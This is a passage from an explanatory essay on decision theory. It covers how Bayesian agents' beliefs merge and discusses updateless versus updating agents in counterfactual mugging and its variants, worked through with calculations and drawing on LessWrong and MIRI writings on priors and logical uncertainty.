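Vovk considers it a big disadvantage that the theorem is "merely asymptotic", meaning it shows that forecasts eventually merge but not how fast. No single rate could hold for every pair of priors, because the two worlds can be arbitrarily hard to tell apart, as with the 0.51 and 0.49 coins. He adds that, for a Bayesian, the theorem describes only what an agent believes will happen. Ben is certain in advance that he and Ada will come to agree, but his certainty depends on his own prior.

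Merging can be slow, as a simulation by QuantEcon shows. Its two agents both allow any probability of heads between 0 and 1, but before any tosses the first expects heads 11 per cent of the time and the second 89 per cent. The simulation drew 80 coins from the first agent's prior and measured the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for any future event. This difference averaged 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, which the second agent had considered extremely unlikely.

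These figures cover every event in the infinite future, including the exact long-run frequency of heads. For the next toss alone, the two agents' forecasts differ by 7/(n + 9) after n tosses, which is 0.014 after 500 tosses and 0.003 after 2,000. Agreement about the next observation is called *weak merger*, and Sterkenburg and de Heide note that it is equivalent to agreement about any fixed number of future observations. Weak merger is enough for agents whose bets all pay out within, say, the next hundred tosses.

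Forecasts of the next observation also obey a bound that holds at every step. Vovk imagines a sceptic who starts with $1 against each of two forecasters and bets at the odds they offer. A large fortune counts as evidence against the forecaster who lost the money. For a coin, the sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts is never larger than the sum of the natural logarithms of the two fortunes. If neither fortune ever exceeds $1,000, the forecasts can differ by 0.1 or more on at most 1,381 tosses. Vovk's own theorem extends the idea to forecasts of the whole future but gives no rate. It doesn't require the two forecasters to agree in advance about what is possible. Either their forecasts merge or the sceptic's fortune against at least one of them grows without limit.

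Even nearly identical beliefs can lead to different acts when two options are almost equally good. In another of QuantEcon's runs, a coin landed heads 386 times in 600 tosses, and the two agents then assigned probabilities of 0.635 and 0.647 to heads on the next toss. If someone offers them a ticket that costs $0.64 and pays $1 on heads, the first agent declines it and the second buys it. More tosses would narrow the range of prices at which they disagree but never eliminate it.

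When the agents disagree in this way, each thinks the other is giving up less than a cent. More generally, suppose their probabilities differ by at most d for every event that matters to the bet, and the best and worst possible payoffs differ by M. Switching from one agent's probabilities to the other's then changes the expected payoff of any act by at most dM. The act that is best according to one agent therefore has an expected payoff within 2dM of the best according to the other, and this margin shrinks to zero as their beliefs merge.

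### Two updateless agents with different priors

Now suppose Ada and Ben are both updateless. By the agreement theorem, each agent's policy prescribes the acts that agent would choose after conditioning. If their priors also meet the condition of the merging theorem, their conditioned probabilities converge along almost every sequence. Their policies therefore differ mainly after short histories and prescribe the same acts after long ones, apart from near-ties, although neither agent has changed its prior.

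If the bet comes after ten tosses, Ada bets on the 0.7 coin after seven or more heads, and Ben does so only after ten. Their policies differ on 175 of the 1,024 possible sequences, and a 0.7 coin will produce one of these 62 per cent of the time. If the bet comes after 100 tosses, Ada needs at least 52 heads and Ben at least 55. A 0.7 coin lands between 52 and 54 heads only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the two will almost always make the same bet.

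An updateless agent therefore keeps all the benefits of learning. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that an agent that selects a policy can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but that the reverse isn't always possible.

The corollary also assumes that the two agents have the same utilities, see the same observations, and bet on things that the observations are evidence about. Agents that choose what to observe may never see the same evidence. In the problem with two slot machines, for example, an agent that gave the doubtful machine a 1/5 chance of paying would play the safe one twice and learn nothing.

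After 14 net heads, Ada and Ben agree about the coin and the bet, but Ada's prior still gives the branch they are in 99 times as much weight as Ben's does. If their actions in this branch also changed a payoff in another, they would have to weigh the two branches against each other, and their different priors could lead them to act differently.

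## Counterfactual mugging: a cost in one branch, a gain in another

Ada and Ben gave very different weights to the branch they were in, but this did not affect their bets. Counterfactual mugging is the simplest problem in which such a difference in weights can change what an agent does.

### The case and its threshold

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and can work out what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. The agent hears about the arrangement only after the toss, when Omega reports tails and asks for the money. Apart from the $100, the agent's choice has no later consequences.

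The agent makes one binary decision, so it has two possible policies. Let p be its prior probability of heads, and count one dollar as one unit of utility.

| Policy | Heads (weight p) | Tails (weight 1 − p) | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +10,000 | −100 | 10,000p − 100(1 − p) |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateless agent pays when 10,000p is greater than 100(1 − p). Dividing both sides by 10,000(1 − p) gives the condition

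p / (1 − p) > 1/100,

which is the same as p > 1/101, or just under one per cent. For a fair coin the policy of paying is worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950, the figure in Nesov's post.

An updating agent conditions on tails before it chooses. Its probability of heads becomes zero for any p below 1, even 99.9 per cent. Paying is then worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses. LessWrong's wiki entry on the case says that an agent would also refuse under either of the two standard theories of choice, causal decision theory (which credits an act only with what it causes) and evidential decision theory (which also credits it with whatever it is a sign of).

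Evaluating whole policies would not change the updating agent's answer. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent that selects a policy while still conditioning on its observations doesn't get the desired effect. After tails, the policy "pay if asked" is worth −100 and "refuse if asked" is worth 0, the same as the acts of paying and refusing. The two agents differ because only the updateless agent still gives weight to heads.

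### Why evidence cannot settle the matter

In the medical test, each act appeared in only one term of the sum, so the branch weights had no bearing on the choice. In the mugging, paying on tails contributes to two terms:

V(pay) = p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (−100).

Dividing the sum by the weight of the tails branch, 1 − p, gives 10,000 × p/(1 − p) − 100. The second term no longer depends on the prior, but the first is now multiplied by the prior odds of heads against tails. No rescaling can remove those odds, because the gain and the loss occur in different branches.

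Observing tails doesn't change the odds in that sum either. Ada's two kinds of coin were rival explanations of the same history, so each toss could shift the odds between them. Heads and tails in the mugging are two different histories that diverge at the toss. The figures p and 1 − p are the prior probabilities that a paying agent will receive $10,000 or lose $100, and learning which happened doesn't change how probable each was beforehand.

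Further evidence of tails does not change this. Suppose a fair coin lands out of the agent's sight, and the agent gets a series of reports of the result before Omega arrives. If the coin landed tails, every report is "tails". If it landed heads, each report independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly being "tails".

| Evidence so far | Updating agent's odds, heads to tails | Odds in the updateless agent's sum |
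|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| One report of tails | 1:10 | 1:1 |
| Two reports of tails | 1:100 | 1:1 |
| Three reports of tails | 1:1,000 | 1:1 |
| Six reports of tails | 1:1,000,000 | 1:1 |
| Six reports and Omega's request | 0 | 1:1 |

The middle column counts only the heads worlds in which every report was wrong, and these become rarer with each report. The right-hand column counts every heads world, whatever reports the agent received there, because Omega's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails, after six reports of "tails" and a request for the money. An updateless agent can therefore be certain of tails and still hand over the $100. Omega could come back every week with a new request based on the same toss, and the odds in the right-hand column would stay at 1:1.

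### The general condition

Suppose an act costs the agent c in branch A, where the agent does it, and brings a gain of g in another branch, B. The ex ante optimal policy includes the act when

P(B) × g > P(A) × c, or equivalently P(B)/P(A) > c/g.

The doctor whose insurer reads the standing orders fits this pattern: P(B)/P(A) is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which exceeds the c/g of 10/6.

If g is zero, the act is never worth its cost, so the weights don't affect the decision, as the agreement theorem requires. They also don't affect it if the act is beneficial in both branches, since both terms are then positive. So the prior odds matter only if the branches are linked so that the act helps in one and harms in the other.

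Demski makes a related distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, the updateless choice is better for the agent in the situation it is in. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the choice benefits other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. He concedes that the claim that updateless choices have higher expected value in mixed-upside cases is subjective and "depends entirely on one's prior".

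*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that has the same structure but no mysterious stranger. Alice draws a High or Low card and may reveal it. Bob can predict how she plays but sees only what she shows him. He states a probability f that her card is High, and she loses f² dollars. Suppose Bob starts from even odds. If Alice never reveals a card, Bob always states 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. If she reveals Low cards, she loses nothing when her card is Low, but she loses a dollar when it is High, because Bob knows that any hidden card is High.

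Hiding a Low card therefore costs Alice 25 cents and saves her 75 cents in the branch where she draws High. By the two-branch condition, she should hide it if her own prior probability of High is above 1/4. Once she sees a Low card, hiding it seems to waste 25 cents, which is why Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

### An imperfect predictor

Omega's perfect foresight is a convenience and the argument doesn't need it. Let q be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever policy the agent has. On heads, a payer now gets the $10,000 with probability q, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1 − q. Paying is worth 10,000pq − 100(1 − p), and refusing is worth 10,000p(1 − q). The agent should pay when the first is larger, that is, when

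p(2q − 1) × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 100.

| Accuracy of the forecast, q | Agent pays if its prior probability of heads is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 |
| 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | never |

With a fair coin and these stakes, paying has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.505, because a payer is then more than one percentage point likelier than a refuser to get the prize. A person who judged character correctly six times in ten could play Omega's role, and paying would beat refusing by 950 on average. One commenter under Nesov's post didn't expect to meet Omega or its opposite, but couldn't rule out fallible human versions of either. A less accurate predictor raises the prior for heads at which paying becomes worthwhile. With a perfect predictor, agents whose priors for heads are 0.1 and 0.5 both pay, but at an accuracy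 of 0.51 only the second does.

### Which changes of prior matter

With a perfect predictor, the value of paying is 10,100p − 100. Agents with priors of p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02 value the policy at 8,990, 4,950 and 102 respectively, so all three pay. An agent with a prior of 0.005 values it at −49.50 and refuses. An agent pays if its prior is above 1/101 and refuses if it is below, so most changes to the prior affect only the size of the expected gain.

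The threshold depends on the stakes. If Omega offered $101 instead of $10,000, the threshold would move to 100/201, or about 0.4975. An agent with a prior of 0.49 would then refuse to pay and one with a prior of 0.50 would pay, and no later evidence about how the coin landed would make them agree. Each agent's choice would lose less than $2 in expectation by the other's prior, just as updating agents lose little in near-ties. Larger stakes at the same ratio would make these losses large, and evidence after the toss still couldn't end the disagreement.

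The p in these sums is the agent's own prior probability, which may differ from Omega's. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one participant considers some muggings bad deals. For example, Omega might ask for $10 because it would have paid $1 million in a world that Omega thought likely but the agent's prior made incredibly unlikely. Under the condition, an updateless agent keeps its $10 if its prior odds for that world are below 1:100,000.

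The story does not supply a prior either. It opens with Omega announcing tails, and in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) Demski notes that whoever applies the theory has to build a prior in which heads was still possible. An updateless agent that started out certain of tails would have p = 0 and would refuse to pay. The claim that updateless agents pay therefore applies only to agents with a suitable prior.

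The prior also has to cover the other parties the agent might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a box releases No-mega with probability n and otherwise releases Omega, who plays the usual game with a fair coin, payers expect $4,950(1 − n) and refusers expect $10,000n. Paying is therefore better when n is below about 0.33. Another commenter, who assumed a prize ten times the payment, got a threshold of 9/29.

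Another commenter in that thread objected that once Omega has appeared, the agent is almost certainly not dealing with No-mega. This would be decisive for an updating agent, but an updateless agent still counts No-mega's prior probability n, because No-mega's payment depends on what the agent would do if Omega appeared. It also counts the prior probability of Demski's "Lizard World", whose inhabitants reward updating. If rewards for refusing are as large and as probable under the prior as rewards for paying, an updateless agent has no reason to pay.

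### Whether the agent should pay

The case for refusing is that the coin landed tails, the agent knows this, and paying $100 gains it nothing. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, different outcomes of a random event occur in different worlds, so an agent might pay in the hope of benefiting someone in another world. Nesov added a postscript to rule this out, stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of worlds, so virtually nobody gets the $10,000. Defenders of paying reply that payers do better on average, but that average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is over whether that branch should count.

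An updateless agent can accept every fact in this argument. It doesn't believe that heads occurred or expect any return on its $100. It uses p to rank policies, while the objection depends on the assumption that an agent must rank them by its present beliefs. No observation could show which way of ranking policies is correct.

But if an agent that refuses to pay had been told about the game before the toss, it would have accepted an offer to turn it into one that pays. By its own calculation, the change would have been worth up to $4,950. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* considers this conclusive, arguing that an AI won't keep a decision procedure it would rather replace. This is a strong argument about what kind of agent to build or become, but it is weaker as advice to someone who first hears of Omega after the toss, when switching no longer has the expected value it had before.

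Some people compare Omega's request to ordinary obligations. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a lottery that sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has two tickets left, one of them the winner. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him. Another commenter objected that the money is partly an investment in a friendship, and someone else doubted that Bob would have made handing over the winnings depend on your willingness to repay him. Both objections seem right, so the intuition about Bob doesn't isolate the feature that makes Omega's request hard.

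Nesov observed that an agent with advance warning could sign a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if it refused Omega. After tails, it would then lose $100 by paying Omega and $1,000 by refusing, so even an updating agent would pay. According to LessWrong's entry, people generally agree that an agent should bind itself in advance if it can, and disagree only about whether an agent that had no chance to do so should pay.

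One answer is that the agent could have made a general commitment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes a commitment to act from now on in whatever way one would have wished to commit to, had one known of the problem when making the commitment. This covers games the agent had not yet heard of. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* goes further and gives up the claim that paying is rational when the agent pays. On that account, it pays out of something like loyalty to its past self, and the theory of which commitments to make is separate from the theory of rational choice.

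A general commitment can justify paying, but whether it does depends on the probabilities the agent had when it made the commitment. Suppose someone offers the updating agent a contract to pay, which Omega will take into account. After one report that the coin landed tails, the contract is worth about 818 and the agent signs. After two reports it is worth exactly zero, and after three it is worth −90. An agent that made its general commitment before the toss would therefore pay, and one that made it after three reports would not. Committing never looked worthwhile to an agent created with the knowledge that the coin had landed tails, and *Disentangling four motivations* accepts that the argument from commitment may not apply to such an agent.

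In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne put forward a principle in defence of standard decision theory. It holds that a bad result is no objection to a rule if the people following it would have escaped that result by committing themselves beforehand, had they been able to. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If Meacham is right, defenders of updating can't dismiss the lost $4,950 on the grounds that the agent had no way to commit. It still doesn't follow that the unwarned agent should pay, since rival rules may have worse problems.

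**The best policy overall.** *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that a policy better captures what people mean by the best available action. It adds that whenever the two methods disagree, agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on what they see. In the mugging, "outperform" has to mean a higher average under the prior. Among agents that see tails, refusers finish $100 ahead of payers, and among those that see heads, payers finish $10,000 ahead. Someone who doubts that the prior is the right standard will not accept a ranking made with it. (A symmetrical variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, avoids the difficulty by making payers richer however the coin lands.)

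The best-policy argument is more persuasive when the agent trusts its prior than when the prior was a rough guess that the agent has since learned to distrust. Demski and Garrabrant remark in *Embedded Agency* that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. An agent that had never conceived of Omega before meeting it has no p and must reconstruct one, and a reconstruction made after the toss can be biased in either direction.

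Omega may make its forecast by simulating the agent and asking the copy for $100. An agent that gets the request then can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or a copy after heads. If Omega runs one copy, and only on heads, the request is equally likely on either result, so it is no evidence about the coin. An updating agent that cares about its original's winnings then keeps the odds p/(1 − p) and pays when p is above the same threshold of 1/101.

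This argument reaches the updateless answer without giving up conditioning, but only by accident. If Omega ran two copies on heads and offered a $100 prize for a $101 payment, an agent that considered itself equally likely to be the original or either copy would put its chance of being a copy at 2/3 and pay, although the policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. The argument also changes the problem, because Omega would be speaking falsely whenever it told a copy that the coin had landed tails. *Disentangling four motivations* notes that this conflicts with the premise that Omega is honest.

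After seeing tails, an agent might still care about the heads branch, but less than it did before. If it keeps a fraction d of the weight it gave that branch, it pays when d × p × 10,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 100. At even odds, any d above 0.01 is enough, but if the prize were $101, d would have to be above 0.99. This fits the common reaction that giving up $100 is reasonable for a lost chance of $10,000 but silly for a lost chance of $101.

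The agent's choice still depends on its prior, because the discount only raises the required odds from 1/100 to 1/(100d). Some of the old inconsistency also remains. At d = 1/2 and even odds, if the prize is between $100 and $200, the agent would want to commit to paying before it sees the toss, but after tails it would refuse. Defenders of the discount have to explain why this is tolerable, and why d should be one half rather than some other number.

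Demski has explored a different compromise, in which the parts of the prior bargain, so a fair coin need not get 50-50 weight. He admits in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that this is hard to apply to the mugging, because the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch. His later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), uses the updating agent's policy as the fallback if bargaining fails, and chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. If the bargainers are "heads" and "tails", paying gains heads 10,000 and loses tails 100. The product is negative, so the agent refuses at any p.

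The result changes if the bargainers are hypotheses about the coin, such as one that gives heads a 0.6 chance and one that gives it a 0.4 chance. A policy of paying has an expected value of 5,960 under the first and 3,940 under the second, so the bargainers agree to pay without settling which hypothesis is right. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on how it divides its prior into bargainers, and the mugging itself gives no reason to prefer one division over the other.

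## Evidence that arrives before the fork and after it

An agent that meets Omega has usually seen many coins already. That earlier evidence can change the odds the agent uses in its calculation, but a report of how Omega's coin landed doesn't. The difference is whether the evidence arrives before or after the *fork*, the last history that two branches share before an observation separates them. In counterfactual mugging, the fork comes just before the agent learns anything about the result of the toss.

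### Why the weight of the fork cancels

Let h1 and h2 be two linked histories with fork a. The agent can reach h1 only by way of a, so P(h1) = P(a) × P(h1 | a), and the same holds for h2. Dividing one by the other gives

P(h1) / P(h2) = P(h1 | a) / P(h2 | a).

The weight of the fork, P(a), cancels when the agent compares paying with refusing. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a one in a million chance of meeting Omega. The heads and tails branches then weigh half a millionth each, and the policy of paying is worth about half a cent instead of $4,950. The odds between the branches are still 1:1, so this agent pays, as it would if it had always expected to meet Omega.

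The probabilities on the right-hand side are conditional on a, so they are the ones an updating agent would hold at the fork, given everything it had seen by then. Later observations don't change them. A link therefore preserves the prior only as updated on the evidence from before the fork.

### Self-contained subtrees

Many problems contain more than one pair of linked histories, so the result needs a more general form. A *self-contained subtree* is a history together with all its continuations, none of which is linked to any branch outside it. If r is the history at its root, the value of a policy splits into two parts:

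V(π) = P(r) × V(π | r) + the value of everything outside the subtree.

V(π | r) is the expected utility of following π from r onward, conditional on r. The actions π prescribes inside the subtree affect only this term, because neither the payoffs outside the subtree nor the chance of reaching r depends on them. As in the agreement theorem, an ex ante optimal policy must therefore continue from r in a way that maximizes expected utility conditional on r, as long as P(r) isn't zero.

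So an agent can condition on everything it has seen up to r, choose a complete policy for what follows, and keep to it. Apart from ties, it will then act as if it had chosen its whole policy at the outset.

The whole tree of histories is always self-contained, since nothing lies outside it. If no branches are linked, every history is the root of a self-contained subtree, and the result reduces to the agreement theorem. When only some branches are linked, an agent can safely condition on evidence up to the latest such root on its path. For example, what Jeffrey's buyer would do after the Democrat's victory affects how hard the Democrat's backers campaign, so he can't treat the victory as a root. His latest root lies before the campaign.

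Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes an imaginary critic who similarly says that an updateless agent departs from the best play within a subtree only when it has a good reason. The derivation supports the critic if "a good reason" means a link to a branch outside the subtree. Demski replies that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good.

The derivation also needs a prior that stays the same whatever problem the agent faces. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) contrasts Bayesians with decision makers who guard against the worst case. A Bayesian's prior describes their beliefs and keeps them dynamically consistent in any decision problem. Worst-case decision makers can choose as if they held a "least favourable" prior, but this prior depends on the problem and the available rules. If one of them reached r and worked out a least favourable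 prior for the remaining problem, the new prior might not match the old one conditioned on r.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose Omega uses a bent coin with an unknown chance of heads. Two agents, Cora and Dan, watch 100 tosses. Omega then tosses the coin once more and makes the usual offer.

A *Beta* prior describes beliefs about an unknown chance. Under Beta(m, n), the probability that the next toss lands heads is m/(m + n). Each head the agent sees adds one to m, and each tail adds one to n. Cora starts with Beta(1, 200), so she thinks heads very unlikely. Dan starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each pays if their probability of heads at the fork is above the threshold of 1/101, or about 0.0099.

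| Evidence before the fork | Cora's probability of heads | Dan's probability of heads | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 1/201 ≈ 0.0050 | 1/2 | Dan |
| 100 tosses, no heads | 1/301 ≈ 0.0033 | 1/102 ≈ 0.0098 | Neither |
| 100 tosses, 1 head | 2/301 ≈ 0.0066 | 2/102 ≈ 0.0196 | Dan |
| 100 tosses, 2 heads | 3/301 ≈ 0.0100 | 3/102 ≈ 0.0294 | Both |
| 100 tosses, 50 heads | 51/301 ≈ 0.169 | 51/102 = 0.5 | Both |

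Without evidence, Cora expects to lose about $50 by adopting a policy of paying, so she refuses. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, she values the same policy at about $1,611 and pays, as Dan does. They disagree only if exactly one of the 100 tosses lands heads. Both can be updateless throughout. Before the first toss, Cora could have written down her policy of paying if the record shows at least two heads.

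Omega's toss is also evidence about the coin. Once it lands tails, Cora's probability that the *next* toss will land heads drops from 51/301 to 51/302. This doesn't affect whether she should pay now, because the fork for this toss has already passed, but it does matter if Omega tosses the coin again.

Suppose there had been no earlier tosses, and Omega came every week, tossed the coin and announced the result. Cora would refuse at first and begin to pay after seeing her second head, unless 100 tails had come up by then. If the coin is fair, the second head takes four weeks on average.

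### Evidence that both branches share

Evidence can affect the odds even if it reaches the agent after the toss. Suppose Omega tells Cora that the coin landed tails, then hands her the record of the 100 earlier tosses, which shows 50 heads. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid her if she would have paid after tails with the same record. The linked histories are "tails, 50 heads in the record" and "heads, 50 heads in the record". Because both contain the record, their odds are 51:250, heads to tails, and Cora pays. She would have done the same if she had read the record first.

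The result would be different if, on heads, Omega ignored the real record, made one up at random using the probabilities in Cora's prior, and paid her if she would have paid after tails with the invented record. Her willingness to pay after reading "50 heads" would then help her even in heads worlds where the true record was quite different, so she would use her original 1/201 probability of heads. For each time she expected to read this record, paying would gain her 10,000/201, or about $50, and cost her 100 × 250/301, or about $83, so she would refuse.

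The test for any piece of evidence is therefore whether the worlds at the other end of the link also contain it. Six reports of "tails" fail this test because most heads worlds don't contain them.

Evidence that arrives after the fork can still matter by changing the stakes. Suppose that after learning that the coin landed tails, the agent receives a letter showing that losing $100 this week would cost it its home, a loss of $20,000. The letter was equally likely on heads or tails, and Omega takes it into account on heads. The odds are still 1:1, but the cost is twice the gain, so the ex ante optimal policy is to refuse after such a letter and pay otherwise.

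### A reward in the other kind of world

Suppose Omega also promises to give Cora and Dan $1 if the 100 tosses produce no heads and they would have refused to pay after a record of 50 heads. This promise links worlds where the coin is heavily biased to worlds where it is roughly fair, and these worlds fork before the first of the 100 tosses.

With several links, an act that costs c at history h is worth doing when

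Σ_j [P(h_j) / P(h)] × g_j > c,

where g_j is what the act gains, or loses if negative, at each linked history h_j. Each ratio depends only on the probabilities at the fork of that particular pair.

Suppose the record shows 50 heads and Omega's toss lands tails. For Dan, the heads branch is as probable as the tails branch, so the $10,000 prize counts in full. His prior gives every number of heads in 100 tosses the same probability, 1/101, so a record of no heads is twice as probable as 50 heads followed by tails. The $1 he would forgo therefore counts as $2. The sum is $9,998, far above the $100 cost, so he pays.

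For Cora, the prize counts as 10,000 × 51/250 = 2,040 dollars. Her prior puts the probability of no heads in 100 tosses at 2/3 and the probability of exactly 50 heads at about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁹. The forgone dollar therefore counts as roughly 3 × 10²⁸ dollars, so she refuses.

Before the second promise, the evidence had brought Cora and Dan into agreement. After it, they choose differently because of a one-dollar reward in a world that both now know to be unreal. The reward would have to be worth nearly $5,000 to change Dan's choice, but even one cent would change Cora's. Seeing more tosses wouldn't bring them back into agreement. If heads kept coming up half the time, the weight of Cora's branch relative to Dan's would keep falling, from about 10⁻²⁷ after 100 tosses towards 10⁻⁵⁸.

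### One coin, every week, for ever

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a mugging in which Omega returns every week forever, always referring to the same coin toss. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100 each time. If it landed heads, Omega pays $10,000 in every week in which a simulated copy of the agent would have paid. Demski assumes that utility is linear in money and discounts later weeks so that the total stays finite.

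The fork comes before the first visit, so the odds are 1:1 every week. Each week's payment adds 4,950 to the policy's value before discounting, and an updateless agent that pays once will keep paying every week. Demski expects many readers to doubt this by the hundredth week, when the heads world may seem imaginary and the payments foolish.

The doubt might rest on the greater risk of a single toss. Over 100 weeks, a policy of paying is worth $495,000 on average whether Omega tosses a fair coin every week or only once. With weekly tosses, a payer ends up behind only if every toss lands tails, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. With a single toss, a payer has an even chance of being $10,000 behind and, if so, will keep losing money after that.

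The two arrangements also differ in how long a bad prior affects behaviour. Cora started out too pessimistic about heads, and with fresh tosses her mistake lasted about a month. With one toss, her initial probability of 1/201 would make her refuse every week for ever. An agent that started at 1/2 would pay every week for ever, and no report of how the coin landed could make the two act alike.

Evidence about the coin itself could make the agent stop paying, although evidence about the result of the toss cannot. Suppose that in the third year the agent finds a document from the mint showing that the coin was weighted to land heads only once in 1,000 tosses. The document exists however the coin landed, and since then Omega's payments on heads have depended on what the agent would do after both seeing tails and reading the document. The linked histories now share the document, so the odds of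 heads fall to 1:999 and the agent stops paying.

Demski also sketches an agent that would pay only some of the time. Omega will come five times, and the agent has $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails, a rule taken from bargaining theory. Never paying gives 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives the highest product, 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000. Paying three times gives slightly less, and paying five times gives zero. Paying twice fits the feeling that a few payments are reasonable and endless ones aren't, but this agent doesn't maximise expected utility, so the result about subtrees doesn't apply to it.

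### A coin made from a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega reports that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 for an even digit. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit may think odd and even equally likely, but only one was ever possible. So it is unclear where the fork is, or whether there is one.

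Nesov suggests treating the position of the digit as the random element. Suppose Omega picked position 10,000 at random. Other draws would have led to odd digits, so the fork comes before the draw and the odds are about 1:1, even for an agent that knew every digit. If Omega had instead looked for an even digit before starting the game, no branch would contain an odd one, and paying would gain nothing. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gets a similar effect by having Omega toss a coin to decide whether to ask for money on odd or even digits.

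Omega's forecast is hard to define without a random draw. If Omega ran the agent's program, the agent could compute the digit and pay only when it was odd. Whenever the digit was odd, Omega would then see that the agent pays and hand over the $10,000, and the agent would refuse whenever the digit was even. Nesov's Omega prevents this by replacing the step that works out whether the digit is odd with the opposite of the true answer, then seeing what the edited program does.

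Commenters on Nesov's post objected that such an edit may not have a definite result. One asked how Omega could work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd or 1 were even, since all of the agent's reasoning depends on facts like these. The same commenter thought Omega could work out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is even, by running the program on that message. In that version, the link is between two messages, and the fork comes before the agent receives either.

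An argument about building agents puts the fork in a different place. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that can. The program will face the mugging, and its winnings will go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds the AI accepts, so it writes a program that pays, even though the program will be able to see that the digit is even. The post concludes that an AI that treats mathematical uncertainty like other uncertainty, and wants its successors to act as it would have chosen, seems to need an unchanging prior over mathematics, and so would have to keep paying even when the digit was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

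*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes that an agent should pay in the pi mugging but still compute the digit when offered a straight bet on it. This agrees with the subtree result, if the calculation counts as an observation. In the mugging, the calculation comes after the fork, whereas nothing links a straight bet to any other branch, so there the agent may use everything it can find out. On an even-money $10 bet, a blind guess is worth $0 on average, and computing the digit first is worth $10.

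An algorithm from the workshop gave equal weight to the digit being odd or even and then chose an answer. As a result, it paid in the mugging, but it also accepted straight bets on the digit without computing it. The participants fixed this by having the algorithm choose which program to run next. It could then choose a program that computes the digit and bets on the result, which does better than any fixed answer.

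Some people, including a commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, favour keeping to one's prior about physics while updating on what one learns about logic. Such an agent would pay Omega if the mugging depended on a coin toss, but would refuse if it depended on a digit of pi that the agent had already computed. An AI still uncertain about the digit would not choose to build this agent if it expected the agent to face the pi mugging.

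### Learning the digit or keeping the plan

At the fork, the agent's probabilities for a coin flip come from conditioning its prior on what it has seen, but its probabilities for mathematical statements can change just because it has thought for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the results of long computations, and refines these probabilities over time.

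Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses an early stage of a logical inductor to choose a policy, which can then use the inductor's later state when it acts. This agent pays in the pi mugging if the digit is too hard to compute by the early stage. The early stage acts as the fork, and the designer sets it by hand. Moving it earlier makes the agent pay for easier digits, but Demski warns that the agent must then accept "crazier possibilities", because a less developed inductor has worse beliefs about everything else. He calls the method a dirty hack and offers no principle for choosing the stage. A commenter suggested letting an even earlier stage choose it, but someone would still have to choose that earlier stage. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski also notes that it is confusing what the "real prior" is when the uncertainty is mathematical.

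The choice of stage involves a trade-off. An agent that expects muggings on digits of pi has a reason to keep its acts independent of the digits, because this lets it coordinate with the selves it would have been if the digits had been different. But it also has a reason to learn mathematics, which is useful for almost everything else. It can do both if it can work out in advance which situations call for which response, as in the workshop's proposal. If instead it would always act on a digit after learning it, learning the digit costs $4,950 in expectation for every mugging that depends on it. If the chance of such a mugging is one in 1,000, the digit is worth learning only if its other uses are worth more than $4.95.

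Information never has to hurt an updateless agent with unlimited computing power, because the agent can finish its plan before anything happens and then respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. A real agent has to calculate what its earlier self would have wanted, and the results are further information that its plan didn't cover. If it let none of those results affect its plan, it would have to settle for a very crude one.

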